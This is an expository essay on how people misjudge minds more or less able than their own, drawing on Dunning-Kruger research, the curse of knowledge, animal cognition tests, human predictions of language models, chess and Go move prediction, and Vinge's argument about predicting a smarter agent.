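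Teaching did bring the estimates down. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 140 people tried a kind of logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

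The lowest scorers on these puzzles thought they had done better than 55 percent of their peers, when they had beaten about 12 percent. Some participants then had a 20-minute lesson on how to solve the puzzles. Afterwards, the low scorers among them rated their earlier performance 19 points lower and their general logical ability 10 points lower, although the lesson had probably improved that ability. They could recognise the better answer once they knew why it was better, and 20 minutes was enough to teach them this because they had little to learn.

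### Spotting the best paper in the pile

Dunning and Jeremy Cone later studied how people judge others' work. In SmartPlanet's interview *Q&A*, Dunning describes giving people a test of logical reasoning and then showing them other students' papers, which ranged from terrible to perfect. They then estimated how many of the 20 answers on each paper were right. They judged a paper with about four right answers accurately, but thought, on average, that a perfect paper had only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. They agreed about who had done worst, but not about who had done best.

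Judges who marked the papers by comparing them with their own answers would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose a judge can solve only the 12 easiest questions. He gives a perfect paper 12 points, because it differs from his own on the other eight. A paper with only the four easiest questions right gets 4 points, plus one for each mistake he shares. He would give full marks only to a paper that matched his own, mistakes included. Judges with different weaknesses would also disagree about which paper was best, while a very poor paper would differ from nearly every judge's answers.

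Real judges are less mechanical, since a good answer sometimes persuades a person who would never have thought of it. This is more likely when the answer comes with reasons. "A and 7" looks like a mistake to someone who chose A and 4, but a sentence of explanation may change her mind.

In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator" and warns that asking more people may not solve it. A crowd's average is a good guess when its members make unrelated mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel. But if most people share a mistake, they will outvote the few who have the best answer. For example, a group that voted on the card puzzle would probably reject the correct answer, A and 7.

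Dunning's favourite example from outside the laboratory is Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. It had mixed reviews when it came out in 1958, but half a century later critics in a British Film Institute poll voted it the greatest film ever made. This is weaker evidence than the logic test, because a film's quality can't be checked against an answer key and the critics' taste may have changed. As Dunning acknowledges, the example also can't show how often people miss great work altogether, because great work that no one ever recognised can't be counted.

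### How much of the pattern is noise?

Kruger and Dunning are best known for a graph in which the lowest scorers greatly overestimate themselves and the highest scorers underestimate themselves a little. Critics have pointed out that the same pattern can appear even if low scorers are no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose that nobody has any idea how well they did, and that people at every level guess, on average, that they beat 65 percent of the others. The bottom quarter will then overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 percentile points and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by 22.5, producing a graph much like Kruger and Dunning's.

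Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made an objection of this kind in 2002, explaining the pattern by people's general tendency to think themselves above average, together with regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other. Luck on the test makes the effect stronger, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and may be right to rate their grammar higher.

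How large these errors look also depends on how people state their estimates. Fortune (2023) points out that the errors look modest when students estimate how many questions they got right. In one set of results, the top quarter averaged 17 right answers and the bottom quarter about 10, and both groups guessed about 14. When asked to compare themselves with their peers, the top quarter thought they had beaten 68 percent of them and the bottom quarter 62 percent. The bottom quarter's error of four questions became about 50 percentile points, because a percentile also depends on how well everyone else did.

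Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman showed in 2006 that the pattern can reverse. When a task feels hard, nearly everyone gives a low estimate of how they rank against others, which makes low scorers look accurate and high scorers look badly mistaken.

Dunning has answered most of these objections. When he and his colleagues estimated how much luck affected the test scores and corrected for it, the low scorers' overestimates hardly changed. He argues that Burson and colleagues mainly used trivia questions, where people can often tell that they don't know the answer, whereas a wrong answer to a logic problem can seem sensible. Low scorers also overestimate how many questions they got right, while high scorers' estimates are about right. Offering money for accuracy doesn't help. In one study, participants could win $100 by estimating their own score exactly, and nobody did.

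People will also bet on their estimates of themselves. The economist Paul Ferraro let students buy insurance before a final exam. One policy deducted 10 exam points, then added 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. The other deducted 4 points, then added 8 if she finished between the middle and the top quarter. Twice as many students bought the second policy as the first, so they seem to have believed their estimates, but over 80 percent of those who bought the second policy finished in the bottom half.

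The psychologist Patrick Heck and his colleagues designed a study of chess players to answer the statistical objections, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Chess players know and understand their official ratings, and the researchers registered their methods in advance. The weaker players still overestimated themselves. This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it fits Dunning's explanation less well. A player doesn't need to understand good moves to read her own rating, so the double burden can't be the only reason she overestimates her play.

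The noise objection is therefore strongest against the popular version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least able people think they are the best. In the grammar experiment, the bottom quarter rated themselves below the top quarter both times. The objection is much weaker against the results about judging other people's answers. Luck on the grammar test can't explain why the low scorers kept their estimates after seeing better papers. Noise also doesn't explain the results with the logic papers very well. If the judges were only making vague guesses, they would have overrated the worst papers about as much as they underrated the best, but they recognised the worst papers and marked the perfect ones down by seven or eight points. That result deserves some caution, since Dunning described it in an interview without saying how many people took part.

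### Can a leader be too intelligent for the group?

Besides judging single answers, people in groups decide whose advice to follow, and they may prefer someone they can understand to someone who is right. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model of this choice in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain and test it in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

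Simonton assumed that intelligence in a group follows a bell curve, and that people are more willing to follow someone smarter than themselves. He also assumed that they can't understand a leader more than one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) above them. Such a leader's solutions may be too sophisticated and her language too complicated, and she may seem remote. In his model, a leader's influence is the share of the group who are less intelligent than she is but can still understand her, minus the share who are smarter and can find fault with her ideas.

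Let z be the leader's distance above the group's average and c the limit of comprehension, both in standard deviations. F is the normal cumulative curve, so F(z) is the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader. Then:

influence = [F(z) − F(z − c)] − [1 − F(z)] = 2F(z) − F(z − c) − 1

The table shows the result for c = 1, in a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Below her and able to follow | Above her and able to criticise | Difference |
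|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 115 | 34.1% | 15.9% | 18.3 |
| 118 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 130 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 145 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost no critics but also almost no followers, because 98 percent of the group can't understand her.

The best position is where a slightly more intelligent leader would gain as much as she lost. Each person she overtakes counts twice, because that person stops being a critic and becomes a follower. She also loses the people who were only just able to follow her. The number of people near any point x on the bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so at the best position:

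2e^(−z²/2) = e^(−(z − c)²/2)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln 2 = zc − c²/2, and therefore:

z = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

With c = 1, the best position is 0.5 + 0.69, or 1.19 standard deviations above the average, which is about 18 IQ points.

Antonakis and colleagues consider only a limit of one standard deviation, but the formula also works for other limits. If people can follow a leader up to 30 IQ points above them (c = 2), the leader's best position is 1.35 standard deviations above the group's average, or about 20 points. A larger limit lets the leader keep more followers as she moves up, but few critics are left to win over at that level, so the best position hardly changes. It stays between 1.18 and 1.35 standard deviations for any limit between 0.7 and 2. A group's preference for leaders about 18 points above its average is therefore poor evidence of whether people stop understanding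 a leader who is 11 points above them or one who is 30 points above them.

Simonton's model also assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. He argues that simplifying would seem condescending to the less intelligent members and unsophisticated to the rest. But good teachers simplify without offending anyone. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if everybody accepts the simpler message, comprehension no longer matters and more intelligence never hurts a leader.

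### Managers and their ratings

To test the model, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. A total of 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses rated how the managers led, including how well they inspired people and set a strategy. The researchers also had scores for 171 of the managers on a 12-minute intelligence test. The average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111.

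The researchers assumed that the followers had an average IQ of 106, based on the test publisher's figures for office workers, rather than testing them. They added 18 points to predict that ratings would be highest for managers with an IQ of about 124. The actual peak was near 120, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ratings rose steeply with IQ below the peak and fell above it. The decline was clear by a test score that the paper equates with an IQ of 128, though its own conversion formula gives 130. These results control for the managers' personality, age, sex, company and country.

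The downward part of the curve depends on few people. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about 39 of the 171 were above 120 and about ten were above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after it peaks, so the fitted curve could show a decline even if ratings actually levelled off. The bend explained about 3 percent of the differences in ratings, so a manager's IQ was a weak predictor of how people would rate her.

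The peak at 120 is weak evidence for the model's explanation, because several other assumptions would have predicted it exactly. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that the followers' average IQ may have been four points lower than they assumed, or that the managers' jobs depended more on getting along with people than on solving problems. The followers' IQs may also have varied less than those of people in general. If their standard deviation was 12 points instead of 15, the model would put the peak about 14 points above their average, again at 120.

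The model depends on followers having trouble understanding the most intelligent managers, but nobody checked whether they did. Researchers could test this by analyzing different raters separately. If comprehension is the problem, subordinates with low test scores should give the cleverest managers worse ratings, while equally clever bosses should not. But the study averaged all of each manager's ratings and recorded nothing that would identify individual raters.

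The ratings also measure what people thought of their managers rather than what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues illustrate this difference with American presidents. Estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, yet the brightest presidents won by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The evidence about presidents is suggestive at best, because there are only about forty cases and people who know that a president succeeded may be inclined to think he was clever.

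### The 30-point "communication range"

A popular claim goes further than Simonton's model: people whose IQs differ by more than 30 points can't really communicate. The blogger Neuroskeptic traced the claim in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* after seeing it in a Quora answer. The answer credited it to the psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who studied highly intelligent children in the early twentieth century.

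Hollingworth wrote that a child who leads other children must be more intelligent than they are, but not too much more. She thought such leadership generally won't form, or won't last, if the gap is more than about 30 IQ points. She offered this as an observation, not as the result of a study, and she never used the term "communication range".

The wider claim seems to come from Grady Towers, a member of several high-IQ societies who was not a psychologist. In 1987 he published *The Outsiders* in the journal of the Prometheus Society, which admits people who score above 99.997 percent of the population. Towers took Hollingworth's remark to imply that genuine communication becomes impossible beyond a certain gap, but people can talk well with someone they would never choose as a leader. Neuroskeptic found no data behind the figure of 30 points.

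Another reason not to apply Hollingworth's figure to adults is that children's IQs in her day were based on mental age. A 30-point gap between two ten-year-olds meant that one performed like a child three years older than the other. Children three years apart often want to play different games, which could break up a group even if its members understood each other well.

The claim also fits badly with ordinary life. On the IQ bell curve, about one in six random pairs of adults differ by more than 30 points. If the claim were true, a doctor with an IQ of 130 would be unable to communicate properly with nearly half of the general population. Some of her patients will misunderstand her, but an unfamiliar word or a rushed appointment can cause that at any IQ, and researchers would have to rule out such causes before blaming the IQ gap.

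## Why are less able minds misjudged too?

When a patient misunderstands a doctor, the doctor has usually misjudged the patient too, because she expected him to follow what she said. To predict a weaker reasoner, a more able person has to know which mistakes he will make. She can usually solve easy problems as well as hard ones, but knowing the right answer tells her little about his mistakes and can even make her guess worse.

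### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports and past results. They then showed other students the same material plus the actual earnings, and paid them for guessing the first group's average prediction. The informed students should have ignored the actual earnings, which the first group never saw, but their guesses were pulled towards them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth named this effect the curse of knowledge.

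Camerer and colleagues measured the effect as a fraction:

bias = (guess − uninformed prediction) / (truth − uninformed prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.40 a share and the company earned $3.66. An informed student who guesses $3.40 has a bias of 0. One who guesses $3.66, as if the first group had known the result, has a bias of 1. A guess of $3.53 gives a bias of 0.5.

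Students who made the same guesses without seeing the real earnings showed no such bias, so knowing the earnings made people worse at the task. The report of one company, which had earned $3.37 a share in 1979, may show why. It mentioned that an acquisition had lowered this figure by about 30 cents. The remark looks like an obvious clue to a reader who knows that earnings then rose to $3.66, so she expects others to have used it, even though it wouldn't stand out to someone who doesn't know.

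Telling informed students after each guess what the first group had predicted made no clear difference, though only 13 students received this feedback. Students' bias was about half as large when they traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions. People also don't seem to anticipate this bias. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) found that participants valued extra information for predicting how uninformed people would do, even when having it reduced their earnings.

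The best-known illustration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment at Stanford, in which people tapped the rhythm of familiar songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. According to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the tunes, but listeners recognised only three of 120, or 2.5 percent. The listeners heard only knocking, without the melody the tappers had in their heads. These figures may not be exact, because most accounts of the study retell other accounts of Newton's unpublished dissertation.

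### What experts leave out

In 1999 Pamela Hinds tested whether experts can predict how long beginners will need for a task. According to a blog post by the training company OpenSesame, the task was learning to do simple things on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Techniques meant to correct the experts' estimates had little effect, and people with moderate experience may be better judges than experts.

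Practice probably explains much of this. A learner driver has to think about the clutch, the gear lever, the mirror and the order in which to use them. An experienced driver does all this while talking to a passenger. If someone asks her how to pull away, she may say "put it in first and go", because she forgets to mention steps that no longer need her attention. Suppose that saving a message takes nine actions and a beginner needs 20 seconds for each, or three minutes in total. An expert who remembers only three of the actions would expect him to take one minute, even if she judged correctly how slow he is at each.

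These experiments concern knowledge and practice more than intelligence. The students who saw the 1980 earnings were no smarter than those who didn't, and intelligent people may be better at working out what others don't know. In the German study of one-minute videos, more intelligent judges were slightly more accurate. But two minds usually differ most on tasks where the abler one sees something the other doesn't, and the curse of knowledge applies to those tasks. Kruger and Dunning's best grammar students, for example, assumed that others found the test as easy as they did.

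### The horse and the elephants

A beginner can say which instruction confused him, but an animal can't, so people have to infer what it understands from what it does. They have both overestimated and underestimated how much animals understand.

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A committee looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers. For example, one person whispered a number to Hans and another whispered a second, so that neither knew the sum. Hans almost always failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number.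 Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

The audience had credited Hans with arithmetic he couldn't do, but they had also overlooked his ability to read movements so small that people didn't know they were making them. The committee had missed these movements too.

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a safeguard against overrating animals. His rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would be enough. Morgan had watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog used to put its head through the railings to look out, and one day it happened to lift the latch, but it took several weeks to do this reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen it learn might have thought that the dog understood latches.

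Researchers made the opposite mistake with elephants. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. An animal that looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on itself seems to know that the reflection is its own. Elephants failed the test in the 1980s, when the mirrors were small for an elephant and out of reach. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square, which they could walk up to and touch. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched the mark on her head with her trunk.

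Only one of the three elephants touched the mark, which is weak evidence about elephants in general. The new mirror was larger and closer, so we can't tell which change mattered. The other two elephants may not have recognised themselves, or may not have cared about the mark. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that an animal can fail the test because it has no wish to remove the mark. Elephants throw dirt over their backs, so they might well ignore some paint.

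Someone who followed Morgan's canon would have concluded from the early tests that elephants don't recognise themselves. Critics object that the canon pushes all mistakes in one direction more than it reduces them. Suppose a simple and a sophisticated explanation both fit an animal's behaviour in 100 cases, and the sophisticated one is true in 30. An observer who always prefers the simple one will be wrong 30 times, each time by underrating the animal. De Waal calls this error anthropodenial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as missing or dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in a recognisably human form.

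The canon is a reasonable place to start if the observer then looks for a test that can distinguish between the two explanations, as Pfungst did. Morgan allowed a higher explanation when there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher ability. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Millière and Rathkopf quote, thinks observers need no special rule: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

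### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail asked what it would take to show that one species is more intelligent than another. If rats solve a problem and goldfish don't, the goldfish may be less intelligent, or they may be less hungry, see the signals less clearly, or find the required movement awkward. Macphail argued that researchers had not ruled out such explanations for any of the supposed differences in intelligence between non-human vertebrates. He therefore proposed assuming that these species were equally intelligent until somebody proved otherwise. He made an exception for humans because of language, which bears on the dispute over whether people differ from other animals in kind.

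The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had earlier suggested a way to rule out these explanations. Nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but a researcher can test fish at many levels of hunger. If the fish fail at every level, hunger probably isn't the reason. The researcher can then vary the size of the reward and the brightness of the signals in the same way.

Read strictly, Macphail's challenge sets too high a standard, because there is always another possible irrelevant reason for a failure, and so nobody could ever show a difference. Suppose a species had an even chance of failing any one test for some irrelevant reason. If those reasons were unrelated, it would fail five quite different tests for irrelevant reasons only about 3 percent of the time. But Macphail was right about single tests, since a zero on one test may show only a floor effect, or that the mirror was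 too small.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers consider both possibilities with people, but almost always consider only the first with language models. These researchers question whether a model's success shows competence, but seldom question whether its failure shows a lack of it.

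Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. In one of their examples, a researcher tests a model's grammar either by asking it which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better when tested the second way. A model may track grammar when it predicts words but still do badly at answering questions about grammar, which is a separate skill.

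Unequal test conditions can also create a false difference in ability. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. When he put a few examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as people or better.

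It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the ability it is meant to measure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, which the models did badly without software tools. The dispute is partly about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy here or only an obstacle to it. Bitterman's method would help, which here means giving the models a counting tool. If they then solve the shuffled puzzles, they were failing at counting, and if they still fail, counting doesn't explain the failure.

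Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the view that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They accept that a program with a giant table of memorised sums can't really add, because it would fail on a new sum. But they argue that a program with a general method for adding can add, even if no human uses that method.

People sometimes judge other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". A researcher who dismisses people's grammatical slips as tiredness but counts every slip by a model as ignorance is comparing the model with an ideal speaker who doesn't exist.

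### From one answer to the next

Most people who use an AI model see a few of its answers and guess what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

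Their argument explains how a more capable model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, he trusts it equally with all three subjects, and it gets a third of the answers wrong.

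Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when mistaken trust and mistaken doubt mattered equally, and worst when mistaken trust mattered 99 times as much. But the scores in that comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a small language model, BERT, so the reversal is weak evidence about people. Newer models have also long since overtaken the ones tested.

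Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people 67 percent, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to fail more often on those problems. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

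In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI to solve a problem, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones. The AI solved 66 percent of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was humans for the easy ones and AI for the hard ones, but 34 percent chose AI for everything. In a second group, which saw the AI presented as a "black box" without a name or a human manner, only 15 percent did so. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, and the mistake made little difference, since using AI for everything would solve about 13 of the 20 problems on average, compared with about 14 for the best choice.

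More recent evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. But people who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses as long as they can easily learn what they are.

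It is harder to learn what an AI can do when it does many jobs. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed by task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory implies they should. Experience with AI may not help much. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found no evidence that people with more AI experience were better at predicting an AI model's choices. Participants projected their own preferences onto the AI about as much as they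 did onto other people.

How hard people find a question is sometimes a good guide to how hard a model will find it. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did. But it is hard to know when human difficulty will be a poor guide. In a Japanese quiz question from *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), two thirds of people correctly answered "lantern", but a model answered "torch".

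### Chess programs that predict weaker players

Chess offers a cleaner test of whether a stronger mind can predict a weaker one, because websites keep records of millions of games by players at every level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how often chess programs chose the same move as human players rated between 1100 and 1900, on a website where the average rating was 1525. Two of the programs, Stockfish and Leela, try to find the best move and can play far better than any human. The researchers also built Maia, which learns from human games to predict the move a person would make. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players at one level.

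| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Moves it predicted at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 5 moves deep | 1900 | 35.4% |

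Each version of the chess engine Maia best predicted the moves of players near the level it had learned from, usually one step above. Maia's lowest score was 46 percent of moves matched, when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That was as high as the best score from Leela or Stockfish at any of these levels. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

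Weakening a strong chess program may make it lose as often as a weak human, but it didn't make the program play more like one. Websites often weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches, but every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The version that searched 15 moves deep predicted players at almost every level better than the weakened versions did.

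The comparison partly reflects the programs' different purposes, since Stockfish and Leela were built to win and Maia to imitate human players. It therefore shows that playing well isn't enough to predict a weaker player's moves, but not that playing well gets in the way. A result closer to the curse of knowledge is that Maia's predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate when the researchers let it search ahead for better moves before choosing. A record of how players at each level actually play did help Maia. A chess coach can build a small record of this kind by watching a pupil's games, but nobody has a record of how elephants think that is comparable to Maia's 12 million examples.

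## Can anyone predict a mind smarter than their own?

A pupil who could predict all of his chess coach's moves would play as well as she does, because he could make whatever move she would make in his position. So if he plays worse than she does, he can't predict all her moves.

This argument is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and later tried to write a similar one about a human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

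Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that if you knew where the chess program Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who want to write a program that plays better than any human have to give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

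### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows only that a weaker player will fail to predict some of the moves. When the world champion has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it. A weaker player might predict nearly all of a champion's moves and still lose because of the few she missed. Even with a 99 percent chance of predicting each move, she has only a 67 percent chance of predicting all 40 of his moves in a game.

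The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a general proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict it accurately. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict its decisions better than chance.

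He also concludes that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible, but this conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. Nobody could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but a programmer who had checked the part of the program that lists legal moves could be sure it would never move a bishop like a knight.

The prediction also has to come in time, so "weaker" here means weaker within the time available. A reader commenting on Arbital's article points out that someone could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program on paper, as Turing did with a much simpler one. A single move would take centuries, and a person with that much time and paper would also be as good at chess as Deep Blue, so the example doesn't refute the argument.

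Another premise is that someone who knows the right move can make it. That is true in chess, but a tennis fan who knows where the champion will serve still can't hit the serve. So the argument applies to choosing an action, not to carrying it out. Inside information doesn't refute the argument either. A secretary who has seen a surgeon's diary can predict next week's operations, but not what he would decide about a patient he hasn't met.

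Very simple games are an exception. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no mind, however smart, can do better than draw against them. A perfect player's opening move might still surprise them, since all nine squares lead to a draw with best play, but the surprise would give that player no advantage.

### Guessing a stronger player's moves

One experiment suggests that a good player of the board game Go can guess other people's moves about half the time. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained neural networks to predict the next move in games from an internet server. One of the researchers, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, tried the same task on a random sample of positions. He guessed the recorded move 52 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 5.8 percentage points, and the best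 network managed 55 percent. Random guesses would usually be right less than 1 percent of the time, because a Go board has 361 points.

The games were played by people of varying rank, with more from the lower dan ranks than the higher ones. The researcher was therefore often guessing the moves of players weaker than himself, so his guesses were not a test of predicting stronger players. A direct test would give amateurs positions from the games of much stronger players and compare their guesses with those of players at that level.

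The experiment is a better test of another part of Vinge's argument, that someone who can predict good players can play like them. Maddison and colleagues had their networks play against GnuGo, an older Go program. On each turn, a network made the move it rated an expert most likely to make.

| Network | Moves predicted correctly | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3.4% |
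| 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The networks that predicted better also played better. The 12-layer network won 68 percent of its games against a fixed opponent when the researchers set it to imitate the highest-ranked players, and 49 percent when they set it to imitate 1 dan players. Playing strength also depends on how bad the wrong predictions are, since a wrong prediction may be a blunder or a move just as good as the expert's. A network built by another team predicted only 44 percent of moves correctly and still won 86 percent of its games against GnuGo.

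Chess records give a rough estimate of how often people can predict a much stronger player's moves. In the study that introduced Maia, the program Stockfish chose the same move as players rated 1900 in about 41 percent of positions. If those players had guessed that Stockfish would choose the same moves they did, they would have been right about 41 percent of the time. They might have done better if they had been trying to predict its moves. Weaker players agreed with Stockfish less often, which fits Vinge's argument. *Four Data Science Curveballs* lists how often a player picks a chess program's first choice as a measure of how well the player performs.

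### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Someone who plays Deep Blue can be nearly certain of losing without knowing its next move. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As an observer becomes more convinced that a player is strong, she becomes less sure of its moves and more sure that it will win.

Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at the next junction, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport. You could have predicted this even if he lived in a different part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

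A prediction about the whole game isn't just the sum of predictions about each move. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks its move in each position at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your prediction for the next move is then the same for both players, but you should expect RandomBlue to play much worse.

Suppose you assign a total probability of 5 percent, in each position, to moves that would lose the game. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of these moves, while RandomBlue makes one about every 20 moves and has an 87 percent chance of making at least one in 40. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

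A weak player predicting a champion's moves gives some chance to moves that look sensible but lose, because he doesn't know which they are. A random player who picks moves according to those predictions will therefore sometimes make them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *expected creative surprises* objected that if you are certain a champion would never make some dreadful move, you will give it no chance, so the random player won't make it either. That is right only about moves that anyone can see are dreadful.

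To predict the result, an observer has to know what the other mind is trying to do. When a friend drives you to the airport, you can predict that you'll get there because you know he wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. If you got into a stranger's car without knowing where he wanted to go, his skill as a driver wouldn't help you predict where you would end up.

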